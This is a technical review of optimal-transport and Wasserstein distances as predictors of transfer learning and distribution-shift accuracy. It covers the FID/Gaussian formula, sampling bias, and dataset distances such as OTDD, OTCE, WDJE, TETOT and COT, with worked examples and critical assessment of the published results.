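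Slicing also gives a separate matching for each direction, so it doesn't show which source images correspond to which target images. *An Introduction to Sliced Optimal Transport* (Nguyen, 2025) reviews variants that give some directions more weight or recover a single transport plan.

### The Gaussian formula

If both distributions are Gaussian, with means μ and ν and covariance matrices A and B, no optimisation is necessary:

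W2² = ‖μ − ν‖² + trace(A + B − 2(A^½ B A^½)^½)

In one dimension, the trace term reduces to the squared difference between the standard deviations. If the target mean is 3 above the source mean, and the standard deviations are 1 for the source and 2 for the target, then W2² = 3² + (2 − 1)² = 10, and W2 = √10, or about 3.16. The optimal plan sends a point z standard deviations above the source mean to the point z standard deviations above the target mean. This moves each point by 3 + z, and the average of (3 + z)² is 10, which equals W2².

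Researchers who build image generators call the squared version the Fréchet Inception Distance, or FID. They pass real and generated images through a fixed network, often Inception, and compute the distance from the means and covariances of the resulting features, with a lower score being better.

The formula needs only means and covariances, so it works without the source images, which may be private. But it ignores every other feature of the distributions, as Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Lightspeed Geometric Dataset Distance via Sliced Optimal Transport*. For example, a distribution with half its mass at −1 and half at +1 has the same mean and variance as a standard Gaussian, so the formula gives 0, while the true W2 is about 0.64. The formula's value never exceeds the true W2.

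Mehra and colleagues tested whether the formula could predict how accurately eight network architectures would classify cartoons after training on the other three PACS styles. Its correlation with accuracy was −0.60, compared with −0.75 for their main method. The Gaussian assumption may not explain the whole gap, because the simpler version also used squared distances, skipped normalisation and left out a term for predicted labels. With only eight architectures, the gap could also be partly due to chance.

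### Samples from the same distribution are a positive distance apart

If you toss a fair coin 100 times, recording tails as 0 and heads as 1, and then repeat this, W1 between the two sets of results is the absolute difference between their proportions of heads. This difference averages about 0.056, although the true distance is 0 because both sets come from the same coin. The average error shrinks like 1/√n, so four times as many tosses halve it.

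In more than two dimensions, W1 can converge much more slowly. Fournier and Guillin (2013) sketch the reason in *On the rate of convergence in Wasserstein distance of the empirical measure*. If we divide a d-dimensional cube into n equal boxes and scatter n points in it at random, more than a third of the boxes will typically be empty. Much of the mass that belongs in the empty boxes is at a distance comparable to a box's side from the nearest sample point. The sides are proportional to n^(−1/d), so the error cannot shrink faster than that.

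Halving the error therefore takes 2^d times as much data. For d = 10 the factor is 1,024, so a sample of 1,000 images would have to grow to about a million. For d = 2,048 the factor has 617 digits.

The shortcuts partly avoid this problem. Genevay and colleagues prove that the error in estimating the regularised cost shrinks like 1/√n in any dimension, although the constant grows as ε shrinks. Estimates of sliced distances also converge like 1/√n. These rates describe convergence to the regularised or sliced distance, not to W1.

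The Gaussian formula has its own bias. According to *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the bias can be of order d²/n for Gaussian data, while the random variation between repeated samples is only of order √(d/n) once n exceeds d. Repeated measurements can therefore agree with each other and still be wrong. In *CompDiff enables fair and zero shot medical image generation across demographic intersections* (2026), with the generator and the pool of images fixed, reducing the sample from 600 images to 150 raised the score by 12.3%, and reducing it to 60 raised the score by 25.1%.

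### Intrinsic dimension

The relevant number of dimensions may be far smaller than 2,048, the number of coordinates, because a network's features may lie near a lower-dimensional curved surface. Similarly, a crumpled sheet of paper occupies three-dimensional space, but two numbers are enough to locate any point on it.

*Sharp asymptotic and finite-sample rates of convergence of empirical measures in Wasserstein distance* (Weed and Bach, 2017) defines a distribution's dimension by how many small balls are needed to cover nearly all of it. If halving the balls' diameter multiplies the number needed by about 2^s, the dimension is s. When s is above 2, the error of W1 estimated from n samples shrinks at roughly n^(−1/s), regardless of the number of coordinates.

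Real features won't lie exactly on a surface, but Weed and Bach show that lying close to one is enough up to a large sample size. If the whole cloud has diameter 1 and every point is within 0.01 of a five-dimensional surface, their bound shrinks at the five-dimensional rate up to about 41 million samples. With ten clusters of radius 0.01, the bound shrinks faster, like 1/√n, up to n = 25,000 samples. This is encouraging for classifiers, whose final features often gather around one centre per class.

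### Does a lower dimension go with better accuracy?

Yu, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Generalization from Embedding Dimension and Distributional Convergence*, used this theory to study generalisation, which is how well a model's performance on its training data carries over to new data from the same distribution. For a fixed trained model, they bound the difference between its true risk and its risk on a sample of n examples by

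sensitivity × (C n^(−1/s) + a random term of order 1/√n) + label-noise terms

Here s is the intrinsic dimension of the features at a given layer. The sensitivity combines the Lipschitz constants of the later layers and of the best possible predictor from those features. At the output there are no later layers, so the sensitivity depends only on the best predictor's smoothness and the loss.

They first trained small networks to compress and reconstruct handwritten digits, with 16 to 512 numbers in the compressed layer. The distance between two sets of features fell as a power of the sample size, as the theory predicts. For a fixed sample size, the distance grew roughly exponentially with the intrinsic dimension s. They count this as confirmation of the theory too, but n^(−1/s) alone would level off as s increases. With 1,000 samples, n^(−1/s) doubles from s = 5 to s = 10, then rises by only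 19% from s = 20 to s = 40.

The main experiment used five ResNets, with 18 to 152 layers, on the small photographs of CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100. For each class, Yu and colleagues measured the intrinsic dimension of the final features and the Sinkhorn distance between validation and test images. They used 500 images per class from each set for CIFAR-10 and 100 for CIFAR-100. Each class in each network gave one data point, for a total of 50 on CIFAR-10 and 500 on CIFAR-100. Both measurements rose with the generalisation gap.

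They then compared ten pretrained image models with ImageNet accuracies from 82.9% to 88.6%, and twelve language models with accuracies from 60% to 91.5% on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another. Models with lower-dimensional features had smaller distances between two halves of the data and higher accuracy. All but one of the language models scored at least 82%, so the one that scored 60% could account for much of the correlation among them. Larger models with better pretraining may also have both lower-dimensional features and higher accuracy, without one causing the other.

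An intervention gives better evidence about cause. Yu and colleagues narrowed the third layer of a six-layer network from 100 units to 10. Intrinsic dimension fell, but the estimated Lipschitz constant of the later layers rose, and the generalisation gap didn't consistently shrink.

These distances are all between two samples from the same distribution, so they measure sampling error, not a shift from source to target. The study supports the idea that feature geometry is related to accuracy, but it doesn't show that a large source-target distance predicts failure.

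### What can change a ranking

Unequal sample sizes can easily lead to datasets being ranked in the wrong order of distance from the source. With 200 images from hospital A and 5,000 from hospital B, sampling error can make A look further from the source than B even when it is closer. Drawing the same number from each helps, but some of the problem remains because the error also depends on the distribution.

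*Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* (2019) finds that two image generators with identical architectures, trained separately, swapped ranks as the sample size changed. *Demystifying MMD GANs* (2018) proves that no unbiased estimator of FID exists and constructs cases in which the estimated FID usually ranks two distributions wrongly. In one such case, with 2,048 features, Chen and colleagues note that even 50,000 samples consistently give the wrong order.

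Combining estimates from two sample sizes can remove most of the bias. If the leading error with n samples is a/n, where a is an unknown constant, one can estimate the distance from two-thirds of the data, double the result, and subtract an estimate made with the remaining third. With N samples in total, the leading errors of the two terms are 2 × 3a/(2N) and 3a/N, which cancel. Chen and colleagues extended this idea to cancel the next error term as well. On generated images, their method was about as accurate with 10,000 samples as the simpler correction was with 50,000.

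The choice of layer can matter just as much. At an early layer, a recoloured copy of the source may be further from the source than a set of unfamiliar objects is, but at a later layer that is insensitive to colour, it may be closer. Yu and colleagues examined 13 layers of a 152-layer ResNet and found that the distance correlated more strongly with generalisation error in deeper layers, with the sharpest rise at the last one. Even at a single layer, rescaling some features more than others can change the ranking of the targets. A ranking that holds across reasonable changes of layer, scaling and sample size is therefore more credible than one from a single setting.

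### Is the distance more than noise?

Many statistical tests compare a measured value with the known distribution of values that would arise by chance. Imaizumi, Ota and Hamaguchi (2019), in *Hypothesis Test and Confidence Analysis with Wasserstein Distance on General Dimension*, explain why no such distribution is available for W1 in two or more dimensions. By duality, W1 is a maximum over all functions with Lipschitz constant 1, and this set of functions is too large for the standard limit theorems to apply. The paper's method approximates the functions with neural networks and simulates the chance distribution, but its guarantee holds only in the limit of large samples.

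A permutation test is simpler and works for any sample size. It pools the source and target vectors, then repeatedly shuffles them, splits them into two groups of the original sizes, and recomputes the distance. If source and target come from the same distribution, the original split is equivalent to a random one, so its distance should not be unusually large. For example, if 12 of 999 shuffles give a distance at least as large as the original, the p-value is (12 + 1)/(999 + 1) = 0.013. Tran and Schreuder prove that the sliced version keeps the false alarm rate at or below the chosen level. It also takes little compute, because the projections need sorting only once for all the shuffles.

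The shuffled distances also show how much of the observed distance is noise. Suppose the observed distance is 0.42 and the shuffled ones all lie between 0.39 and 0.41. The shift is statistically significant, but most of the 0.42 is sampling error. With enough data, even a shift too small to affect accuracy will be statistically significant.

The test assumes that the vectors are independent and that the encoder treats both groups alike. Ten scans of the same patient are not ten independent samples, so shuffling them individually can produce false alarms. Training images can also produce false alarms, because the encoder has adapted to them and their features may differ from those of new images from the same source. The source sample should therefore come from images that were not used to train the encoder.

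## How can the distance take labels into account?

Unlike the marginal distance, the joint distance detects a change in what the labels mean, because it adds 1 to the distance between any two examples with different labels. But this works only if the two datasets share their labels. If the source contains vehicles and the target contains birds, every source example has a different label from every target example, so the joint distance always equals the marginal distance plus 1. The penalty also doesn't depend on how different two labels are, so it is the same for a husky and a wolf as for a husky and a teapot.

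Between 2020 and 2024, several groups replaced this fixed penalty with something more informative. Their methods differ mainly in how they compare two labels and what information they require about the target. Two papers from 2025 used slicing to speed up the oldest of these methods.

### OTDD: a label as a cloud of examples

Alvarez-Melis and Fusi (2020), in *Geometric Dataset Distances via Optimal Transport*, represent each label by the distribution of its examples' feature vectors. The distance between "husky" in one dataset and "wolf" in another is then the Wasserstein distance between the cloud of huskies and the cloud of wolves. Moving an example x with label y onto an example x′ with label y′ costs

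(d(x, x′)^p + Wp(cloud of y, cloud of y′)^p)^(1/p)

where Wp is W1 for p = 1 and W2 for p = 2. The optimal transport dataset distance, or OTDD, is the smallest average cost over all couplings of the examples. It involves two nested transport problems. The inner one compares two classes, and the outer one uses the results to move the labelled examples.

For example, take four equally weighted examples at 0, 1, 4 and 5 on the number line. In the source, class A is {0, 1} and class B is {4, 5}. The target has the same four examples, but its classes are U = {0, 4} and V = {1, 5}. The marginal distance is 0. With p = 1, the inner problem gives these distances between classes:

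| | U = {0, 4} | V = {1, 5} |
|---|---|---|
| A = {0, 1} | 1.5 | 2.5 |
| B = {4, 5} | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The entry for A and U comes from sending 0 to 0 and 1 to 4, an average distance of (0 + 3)/2 = 1.5. In the outer problem, the best plan leaves every example where it is, so only the label terms remain. The example at 0 goes from A to U (1.5), the one at 1 from A to V (2.5), the one at 4 from B to U (2.5) and the one at 5 from B to V (1.5). OTDD is the average of these four terms, which is 2.

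OTDD changes when the examples are grouped differently, but not when the classes are renamed. If the target had grouped the examples as {0, 1} and {4, 5}, OTDD would be 0 whether the target kept the names A and B, swapped them or used new ones. This is reasonable for fine-tuning, because a new head can easily learn new names for the same groups. For frozen transfer it is a serious gap, because OTDD is 0 even when the labels are swapped and a perfect source model gets every target example wrong.

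Solving the inner problem separately for every pair of examples would take time of order n⁵ log n in the worst case. Alvarez-Melis and Fusi avoid this by computing the distances between classes once and storing them in a table. For a dataset with 10 classes and another with 26, the table has 260 entries. They also give a faster version that treats each class as a Gaussian and uses the formula for W2 between Gaussians. Since the formula's value never exceeds the true W2, the Gaussian version of OTDD never exceeds the exact one.

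Alvarez-Melis and Fusi's first experiment used five sets of small greyscale images: MNIST and USPS (handwritten digits), EMNIST (letters), KMNIST (Japanese characters) and Fashion-MNIST (clothing). They trained a small network on each source, froze its convolutional layers, and retrained the top three layers on each target, ten times per pair. They then measured the percentage change in target error relative to training on the target alone. Pretraining helped more when the source and target were closer. The closest pair was MNIST and EMNIST, not the two sets of digits, and EMNIST was also the best source for MNIST.

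The distance also tracked how changes to the source images affected transfer. Cropping the MNIST digits brought them closer to USPS and improved transfer, while most rotations did the opposite. In another experiment, on seven text datasets that included news articles and product reviews, the researchers fine-tuned the language model BERT on the whole source dataset, then on 100 examples per target class. Smaller distances again went with better results, but training on a source first often made performance much worse than using BERT directly. Even the nearest source may therefore be worse than using no source.

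These distances were computed from pixels for the images and from BERT's features for the texts. The pixel version doesn't depend on any model, so it cannot rank several models trained on the same dataset, though it can help someone choose a dataset to pretrain on. Like the plain Wasserstein distance, OTDD is the same for both directions of transfer.

### OTCE: which labels does the coupling join?

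OTDD puts the labels into the transport cost. Tan, Li and Huang instead computed the coupling from the features alone in *OTCE* ("optimal transport based conditional entropy", 2021), and then examined which labels it paired.

They run Sinkhorn's algorithm on the source model's features, with squared distances as costs. The average cost under the resulting plan is the domain difference. They call it the 1-Wasserstein distance, but with squared costs it is closer to the square of W2. They then add up the mass that the plan moves from each source class s to each target class t. This gives a table P(s, t), from which they compute the task difference:

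H(target label | source label) = −Σ P(s, t) log(P(s, t)/P(s))

where P(s) is the total mass of source class s. This conditional entropy is the uncertainty that remains about an example's target label once we know the source label of its match. In the four-point example, the cheapest plan leaves every example in place. Half of class A then ends up in U and half in V, and the same is true of class B. The entropy is log 2, or about 0.69, the maximum for two classes. If the target groups the examples as the source does, the entropy is 0, whatever the names of the classes. OTCE therefore misses swapped names too.

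The reason for using entropy comes from a simpler case, in which both tasks label the same images. Suppose the source head gives source class s the probability h(s|x) for image x. We can build a target head from it without training, by translating each source class into target classes:

probability of t = Σ P(t|s) h(s|x), summed over s

The sum is at least as large as its term for the correct source class. Taking logarithms and averaging over the images gives

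target loss ≤ source loss + H(target label | source label)

where the loss is cross-entropy. A head trained on the target labels should fit the training data at least as well as this translated one, so low entropy implies a good fit. When the two tasks have different images, the table comes from an estimated coupling and this proof no longer applies. Tan and colleagues therefore add the domain difference, on intuitive grounds:

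OTCE = λ₁ × domain difference + λ₂ × task difference + b

They first standardise both differences, then fit λ₁, λ₂ and b to the accuracies of some transfers they have already run between the same domains.

Their main test used DomainNet, a collection of photographs, paintings, sketches, clip art and quick drawings of 345 kinds of object. They trained a ResNet-18 on each style and transferred it to 100 tasks in each of the other four, making 2,000 transfers, and retrained only the head. They used 10% of the target tasks to fit OTCE's weights. On the rest, the correlation between OTCE and accuracy averaged 0.97 over the five source styles. The average correlation was 0.92 for LEEP, an earlier score based on how well the source model's predictions indicate the target labels.

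The tasks behind these figures had between 10 and 100 classes, and accuracy falls as the number of classes rises. When Tan and colleagues gave every task 50 classes, OTCE's average correlation dropped to 0.58 and LEEP's to 0.43. OTCE still did better, but most of the apparent precision in the earlier figures had come from distinguishing tasks with few classes from tasks with many.

OTCE picked the best of four source models 86% of the time, against 68% for NCE, which uses only the conditional entropy and takes the source model's predictions on the target images as the source labels. Nearly all of this advantage came from one target style, quick drawings, where OTCE was right 98% of the time and NCE 2%. On the other four styles, their success rates were within about one percentage point of each other. The comparison also favours OTCE because it is fitted to earlier transfer results, while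 NCE and LEEP are not.

When the whole network was fine-tuned on only ten examples per class, OTCE's correlation on DomainNet averaged 0.73, against 0.43 for LEEP. With a frozen encoder, OTCE averaged 0.91 on the same small datasets. One would expect fine-tuning to weaken the correlations, because it changes the features used to compute both scores.

### WDJE: is transfer better than no transfer?

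OTDD and OTCE rank sources, but the BERT experiment shows that even a highly ranked source can do harm. Zhan and Zeng (2023), in *To transfer or not transfer*, propose a score that gives a yes-or-no answer. They call it WDJE, for "Wasserstein distance based joint estimation":

WDJE = upper bound on the target risk with transfer − target risk without transfer

A negative score means that transfer is worthwhile. For example, if the bound is 0.30 and a model trained on the target alone has a risk of 0.40, the score is −0.10, which favors transfer. If the bound is 0.55 instead, the score is 0.15, which counts against transfer, even though the actual risk with transfer might be only 0.20. So if the bound is valid, one could trust a negative score, but a positive score might just mean that the bound is loose.

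Their bound is

target risk ≤ source risk + kλ W(features) + W(labels) + kMφ(λ)

Here k is the Lipschitz constant of the loss, and M is the largest difference between two predictions. φ(λ) bounds how often two matched examples have predictions that differ by more than λ times their feature distance. W(features) is the marginal distance, and W(labels) is the Wasserstein distance between the source and target labels, treated as numbers. The formula therefore also covers regression, such as predicting how much longer a machine will last, while OTDD and OTCE both need classes.

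However, the bound is false as stated. In the swapped-label case, half of the labels are 0 and half are 1 in both datasets, so W(labels) is 0. W(features) and the source risk of a perfect source model are also 0. The model's predictions are the same on both datasets, so φ(λ) can be 0 too. The bound then limits the target risk to 0, but the actual risk is 1. The bound fails because W(labels) compares how often each label occurs, not which examples have it. A yes from WDJE therefore doesn't guarantee that transfer will help, although the score may still work when the two tasks use their labels in similar ways. Zhan and Zeng report that it was effective in tests on image classification and on predicting the remaining life of equipment.

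When there are no target labels, Zhan and Zeng replace W(labels) with the average size of the source labels. This is constant for a given source, so only the marginal distance distinguishes between targets. In classification, the constant also depends on how the classes are numbered. The other half of the score, the risk without transfer, still needs an estimate of how well a model trained on the target alone would do, which normally requires labelled target data.

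### Task-relatedness: carrying one task over to another

The task-relatedness bound of Mehra and colleagues accounts for which examples have which label. It applies to a fixed encoder with a new head trained on the target. The bound uses a reference task, which can be any labelled dataset with a trained head, instead of the encoder's training data. This makes it practical for large models whose training data are not public.

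Suppose the reference task has the classes bee, wolf and lion, and the target has cats and dogs. The method reduces the weight of the bees, which are of little use here, and increases the weight of the other two classes. It then relabels the wolves as dogs and the lions as cats, using a table of probabilities that can also split a class between several new labels. Finally, it applies an invertible linear map to the features, to bring the relabelled wolves close to the real dogs and the relabelled lions close to the real cats. The resulting bound is

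target loss ≤ reweighted reference loss + H(new label | reference label) + τ × W1

where τ is the Lipschitz constant of the loss in the features, and W1 compares the transformed reference data with the target, matching only examples with the same label. The entropy term is 0 if each reference class turns into a single target class. If every wolf and every lion had an equal chance of becoming a dog or a cat, it would be log 2. Swapped names cost nothing, because the table can swap them back. That is correct here, since the target head learns from target labels.

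An algorithm searches for the transformations that minimize the bound. It alternates between computing the best coupling for the current transformations and improving the transformations for the current coupling. But in most experiments, Mehra and colleagues chose a reference task with as many classes as the target, paired the classes at random, and learned only the linear map. These choices make the entropy term 0, so the experiments mainly test the other two terms.

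The bounds held, and smaller bounds came with smaller losses. With MNIST as the reference and USPS as the target, for example, the loss was 1.23 and the bound 2.80. With features from CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, the loss on USPS was 2.02 and the bound 2.46. But a head that ignores the image and gives each of the ten digits a probability of 0.1 has a loss of log 10, or 2.30. Both bounds are higher than that, so they don't guarantee even the loss that guessing gives, though they are useful for ranking tasks.

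Mehra and colleagues also used task-relatedness to choose between pretrained models. For speed, they replaced the Wasserstein term with the differences between the means and covariances, which cut the computation to three or four minutes per model, while fine-tuning a model can take most of a day. They compared five ResNets on pets, textures and aircraft. The correlation with accuracy after fine-tuning averaged −0.82 for task-relatedness, 0.76 for OTCE and 0.90 for LEEP. It should be negative for task-relatedness and positive for the other two, so LEEP did best, although correlations over only five models are very uncertain.

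Task-relatedness can also work without target labels. The reference head, adjusted by the same transformations, predicts a label for each target example, and the method uses these pseudo-labels instead. The correlation barely changed for pets (from −0.77 to −0.76) and textures (from −0.97 to −0.91), but for aircraft it fell from −0.72 to −0.16. Mehra and colleagues attribute the small changes for pets and textures to accurate pseudo-labels. The method is therefore least reliable when the reference head transfers badly, which is when a warning would be most useful.

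### Turning each dataset into a vector

Comparing every pair in a library of 100 datasets with OTDD requires solving 4,950 outer transport problems, one per pair. Wasserstein task embedding (WTE) requires fewer. As Nguyen and colleagues describe it, WTE gives each class a short vector, chosen so that the distances between these vectors approximate the Wasserstein distances between the classes. Attaching each example's class vector to its features turns a labelled dataset into an ordinary cloud of points.

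The method then computes a transport plan from one fixed reference cloud to each dataset and records where each reference point goes on average. Listing these destinations in a fixed order gives one long vector per dataset, and the ordinary distance between two vectors approximates the Wasserstein distance between their datasets. The 100 datasets now need only 100 plans, but the method still needs a Wasserstein distance for every pair of classes in the library, which reduces the saving. WTE is also not a distance in the strict sense.

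### Slicing labelled datasets

Slicing works by projecting vectors onto a line, but a label is not a vector. The sliced version of OTDD, s-OTDD, solves this by turning each class into a few numbers. For a random direction θ, a labelled example (x, y) becomes

w₀(θ·x) + w₁m₁(y) + … + w₅m₅(y)

where each m(y) is the average of (θ·x)^λ/λ! over the examples in class y, for a randomly chosen whole number λ. With λ = 1 this is just the class mean, and higher values of λ describe the spread and shape of the class. The weights are random too, with squares that add up to 1. The method sorts the resulting numbers for each dataset, computes the Wasserstein distance between the two sorted lists, and averages over many random draws.

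In the four-point example, suppose each label is represented only by its class mean, and the feature and class mean are weighted by 0.6 and 0.8. The source example at 0 belongs to a class with mean 0.5, so it becomes 0.6 × 0 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The target example at 0 belongs to a class with mean 2, so it becomes 1.6. The four source values are 0.4, 1.0, 6.0 and 6.6, and the four target values are 1.6, 3.0, 4.0 and 5.4. W1 between these lists is 1.6, although the two datasets have identical features.

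The running time of s-OTDD grows like n log n for n examples and doesn't depend on the number of classes. On a machine with 128 gigabytes of memory, s-OTDD could compare halves of the full MNIST and CIFAR-10 datasets, while WTE and the exact and Gaussian versions of OTDD all ran out of memory at around 30,000 images. In an experiment with CIFAR-10 as the target and altered copies of Tiny-ImageNet, a set of small photographs, as sources, s-OTDD still took about 53,000 seconds with 50,000 images per dataset. Exact OTDD took over 74,000 seconds with only 5,000.

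In that experiment, the rank correlation between distance and accuracy after transfer was −0.74 for s-OTDD and −0.70 for exact OTDD. On the text datasets, both methods had a Pearson correlation of 0.48 with the accuracy lost by transferring instead of training on the full target data, and s-OTDD took about a tenth of the time. On MNIST and related datasets, the rank correlation with this drop in accuracy was about 0.4 for s-OTDD, both versions of OTDD, and WTE. s-OTDD therefore predicts transfer about as well as OTDD and is faster, but correlations of 0.4 to 0.5 are modest, whereas the 2020 paper called OTDD "highly predictive" for the same kinds of data.

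s-OTDD can capture only limited detail about a class, because the averages of high powers it uses are numerically unstable. Piening and Beinert (2025), in *Slicing Wasserstein over Wasserstein via Functional Optimal Transport*, avoid powers by projecting a class onto a random direction and sorting the projected values, which gives a staircase-shaped function called the quantile function. For the class {0, 4}, this function is 0 on the first half of [0, 1] and 4 on the second. The quantile function keeps all the information about the projected class, because W2 between two classes on a line equals the root mean squared gap between their quantile functions.

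Piening and Beinert reduce the function to one number by multiplying it by a random smooth curve and taking the average. If the curve averages 0.5 over the first half and −0.3 over the second, the class {0, 4} becomes (0 × 0.5 + 4 × −0.3)/2 = −0.6. A dataset with ten classes becomes ten numbers, which are easy to sort and compare. As before, the method averages over many random draws. It compares only the classes and leaves out the distances between individual examples, so they also left these distances out of OTDD and s-OTDD when comparing the three methods.

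They drew 100 pairs of random subsets of 500 to 1,000 images from each of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. On all three datasets, their distance agreed with OTDD more closely than s-OTDD did. On MNIST, its correlation with OTDD was between 0.90 and 0.94 with 1,000 random projections and about 0.95 with 10,000 or more. They did not time the method on this task. In two other tasks, it took 0.25 seconds instead of 4.5 to compare two groups of ten three-dimensional shapes, and about one second instead of 40 to compare two groups of 32 textures.

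Piening and Beinert then classified the images in each MNIST subset by their five nearest neighbours in the other subset. The correlation between distance and accuracy was about −0.5 for OTDD, −0.45 for their method and −0.35 for s-OTDD. But both subsets come from one dataset, so these distances are largely sampling error, which shrinks as the subsets grow. Larger subsets also give the classifier more neighbours to choose from. Subset size alone could therefore produce much of this correlation and some of the agreement between the methods.

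### What each method needs from the target

| Method | Target labels | Other requirements |
|---|---|---|
| OTDD, s-OTDD, functional slicing, WTE | True labels | Labelled source data |
| OTCE | True labels | Labelled source data, the source model, results of earlier transfers |
| WDJE | Optional for the bound, but normally necessary for the risk without transfer | Labelled source data, the source model's risk, smoothness constants |
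| Task-relatedness | True labels or pseudo-labels | A labelled reference task and a head trained on it |

Most of these methods need labels, so someone monitoring a model on unlabelled data cannot use them without modification. One could use the model's own predictions as labels, as some methods for frozen transfer do. But these predictions depend only on the features, so they cannot reveal swapped labels.

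Someone with target labels can also retrain a head and measure its accuracy, so the main reason to use a label-aware distance is speed. Tan and colleagues estimate that computing OTCE is about 75 times faster than retraining, which matters much more with hundreds of candidate sources than with three. OTDD can also compare datasets before anyone has trained a model on them.

Comparing classes also makes sampling error worse. A target with 5,000 labelled images in 100 classes has only 50 images per class, and OTDD's inner problem compares these small samples. If two targets have the same total number of images, the one with more classes will therefore tend to look further away than it is. The Gaussian version has a related problem. With 50 examples and BERT's 768 features, the estimated covariance matrix has zero variance in at least 719 directions.

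## Does it predict how an unchanged model will do on new data?

A hospital with thousands of unlabeled scans may want to know how accurate a trained classifier will be on them before relying on it. Applying the classifier unchanged is frozen transfer, the use that the risk bounds support best. Some researchers measure how far the latent distribution has moved and check whether accuracy falls as the distance grows. Others measure a Wasserstein distance between the model's output probabilities and a set of labels, and use it directly as an estimate of the error rate.

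### TETOT: feature distance plus predicted labels

Mehra and colleagues call their method TETOT, for "test-time estimation of transferability via optimal transport". It takes a sample of labelled source examples and a sample of unlabelled target examples, runs both through the encoder, and gives each source-target pair the cost

distance between the feature vectors + λ × distance between the source label and the predicted target label

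The source label is a one-hot vector, with 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. The predicted target label is the list of class probabilities from the model's head. If the source example is a dog and the model gives the target example a probability of 0.7 for dog and 0.3 for cat, the label distance is √(0.3² + 0.3²), or about 0.42. The largest possible label distance is √2. TETOT is the smallest average total distance between paired examples over all couplings. With λ = 0, it is the marginal W1.

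The experiments used PACS and VLCS, a set of 10,729 photographs from four collections, showing five kinds of object. The rival predictor was prediction entropy, the average uncertainty in the model's output probabilities on the target, which needs no source data. These are the average correlations with accuracy, where −1 is best:

| What varies | Dataset | TETOT | Prediction entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
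| Network architecture | PACS | −0.62 | −0.40 |
| Network architecture | VLCS | −0.40 | −0.29 |
| Source domain | PACS | −0.94 | −0.47 |
| Source domain | VLCS | −0.92 | −0.58 |
| Target data | PACS | −0.93 | −0.39 |
| Target data | VLCS | −0.80 | −0.34 |

TETOT did better every time, but each correlation for the choice of architecture is over only eight networks, with the same source and target. With eight points, a single correlation has to be beyond about ±0.71 to be statistically significant. The averages are more reliable because they cover 16 combinations of source and target per dataset, but those combinations reuse the same four domains. The weaker results for the choice of architecture also fit the theory, since the source error and the Lipschitz constant change from one network to the next.

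Each target had only four candidate sources: three ResNet-50s, each trained on one of the other domains, and a fourth trained on all three. If distance and accuracy were unrelated and normally distributed, every correlation over four points would be equally likely, so one of −0.94 or lower would occur about 3% of the time. An average of −0.94 over four targets is much less likely to occur by chance. However, the network trained on all three domains saw more images and more variety than the others, so it was probably clearly the most accurate. A distance that was much smaller for that network could therefore correlate strongly with accuracy even if it ranked the other three poorly.

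Varying only the target data gives many more data points. Mehra and colleagues applied 12 kinds of corruption, such as blur, noise and contrast changes, at five levels of severity, giving 60 altered versions of a target domain. As an image gets blurrier, its features move further and the model makes more mistakes, so one would expect a strong correlation. A harder test would be whether a given distance implies the same accuracy whether it comes from blur or from an unfamiliar drawing style.

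In Mehra and colleagues' comparison of architectures trained on three domains, the predicted labels added very little predictive power to the marginal distance. Raising λ from 0 to 1 changed the correlation from −0.74 to −0.76 on PACS and from −0.24 to −0.25 on VLCS. Even the true target labels would have improved the average correlation only from −0.51 to −0.55.

### The same test on wireless signals

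Morais, Alikhani and colleagues (2026), in *Wireless Dataset Similarity*, ran a similar test on radio data. They divided a simulated university campus into 20 areas, with roughly 5,000 phone positions in each. For every position, a simulator calculated how the signal changes between the base station and the phone. They trained one network per area to compress this information into 32 numbers, tested each network on every area, and measured how much worse it did than on its own area. They then correlated this loss with the distance between areas, so a positive correlation means that networks tended to do worse on more distant areas, as a useful distance should predict.

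They repeated the test on two labelled tasks: choosing the best of 32 antenna beams and deciding whether the phone has a clear line of sight to the base station. They computed distances on the raw data, on a two-dimensional map from UMAP (a method that tries to keep neighbouring points together), and on the features of a separate compression network trained on all 20 areas.

| Task | Wasserstein, raw data | Wasserstein, UMAP | Wasserstein, network features | Distance between means, UMAP |
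|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 0.52 | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.86 |
| Beam choice | 0.23 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.79 |
| Line of sight | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.47 |

For compression and beam choice, the representation mattered much more than the choice between the Wasserstein distance and the distance between average points. On the UMAP map, the distance between average points did as well as the Wasserstein distance, although it ignores the shape of the clouds. For line of sight, neither representation improved on the raw data. Comparing the areas one label at a time raised the Wasserstein correlation on the UMAP map to 0.75 for line of sight and 0.80 for beam choice, but this requires target labels.

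The "Wasserstein distance" in this study is an average of one-dimensional distances, one for each coordinate, so it ignores how the coordinates vary together. For example, the point sets {(0,0), (1,1)} and {(0,1), (1,0)} have the same values in each coordinate, so this average is 0, while the true W1 distance is 1.

The correlations also include the 20 pairs, out of 400, that match an area with itself. These pairs have zero distance and zero performance loss by definition, which raises the correlations somewhat. All the areas belong to one simulated campus with one base station, so the study doesn't show that the relation would hold in another city.

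### From a distance to an error rate

A TETOT score of 12 can't be converted into an accuracy without labelled examples from several shifted datasets and a line fitted through the results. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Predicting Out-of-Distribution Error with Confidence Optimal Transport*, raise this objection to feature distances in general. Their alternative, confidence optimal transport (COT), uses the model's output probabilities, so its distance is already on the scale of an error rate.

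The starting point is a simpler method called average confidence. A model's confidence in a prediction is the probability it gives to its top class. If confidence averages 80% on the target, the method estimates an error rate of 20%. The estimate is correct if the model is calibrated on the target, meaning its confidence matches how often it is right. Researchers can calibrate a model on held-out source data, but it may not stay calibrated when the data shifts.

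*Characterizing Out-of-Distribution Error via Optimal Transport* (Lu, Qin and colleagues, 2023) shows that this estimate is a Wasserstein distance. Each output is treated as a point whose coordinates are the class probabilities, and each label as a one-hot vector. The cost of moving an output to a label is the largest difference in any coordinate, which equals 1 minus the probability that the model gave to that label. For example, the cost of moving the output (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) is 0.3 to the first label, 0.8 to the second and 0.9 to the third.

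The label closest to any output is therefore the model's own prediction. If the outputs are transported to the distribution of predicted labels, each goes to its own prediction, and the average distance moved is 1 minus the average confidence. The paper writes this Wasserstein distance as W∞, which usually means the longest distance any mass must travel, but it is W1 with an unusual measure of distance between points. The earlier paper uses half the sum of the coordinate differences, which gives the same result.

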